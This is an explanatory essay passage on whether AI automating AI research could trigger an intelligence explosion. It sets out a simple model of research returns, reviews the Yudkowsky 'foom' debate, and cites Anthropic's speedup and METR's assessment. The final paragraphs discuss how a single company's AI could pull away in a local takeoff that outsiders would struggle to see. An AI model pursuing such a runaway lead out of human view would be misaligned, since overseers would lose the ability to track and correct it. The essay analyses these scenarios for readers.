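Economists and AI researchers disagree about what would happen if AI went from helping with AI research to fully automating it. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises the dispute. The writer Ramez Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research and that returns diminish. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last. Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where answers are checkable and AI has improved very fast. He also thinks an automated researcher could do about fifty times as much work in a week as a person.

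A simple model shows what they need to settle. Suppose AIs do all the research, and each doubling of the total work done so far makes their software more efficient by r doublings. The next doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, because ideas get harder to find. But the AIs now work twice as fast, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2

| r | Work for the next doubling | Time for the next doubling |
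|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 2 times as long |
| 1 | 2 times as much | the same |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 0.7 times as long |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, so Garicano and Imas's finding does not by itself rule out an explosion, which depends on whether r is above 1. Even if it is, the explosion may not be quick. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes eight months, all the doublings together take about 27 months, after which the formula gives infinite ability and no longer applies. A faster start would shorten this, and a shortage of chips for experiments would lengthen it. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next twelve months, but it changed its view several times during the investigation and had little confidence in the conclusion.

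### Has anyone seen the jump?

Nobody has publicly shown a foom as the 2008 debate used the term, in which one AI pulls far ahead of everyone else chiefly by improving itself, even within Yudkowsky's looser limit of two years. Anthropic's speedup built up over about a year, and its researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The leading companies also remain close enough to overtake one another within months.

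AI has improved fastest in single subjects. AlphaGo Zero took days to surpass the skill at Go that humans had developed over centuries. In mathematics, by Patel's account, AI went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. That is very fast, but many developers advanced together for most of that time, and being the best at mathematics does not give an AI control of an economy.

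Yudkowsky can reply that no AI has reached the level at which he felt sure of a foom, so the absence of one so far counts only a little against him. Better evidence for a local takeoff would be a company whose unreleased models pull steadily away from its rivals' while its human researchers contribute less and less. Outsiders would struggle to see that. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and it removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish said publishing what drives the speedup could show other developers how to go faster.
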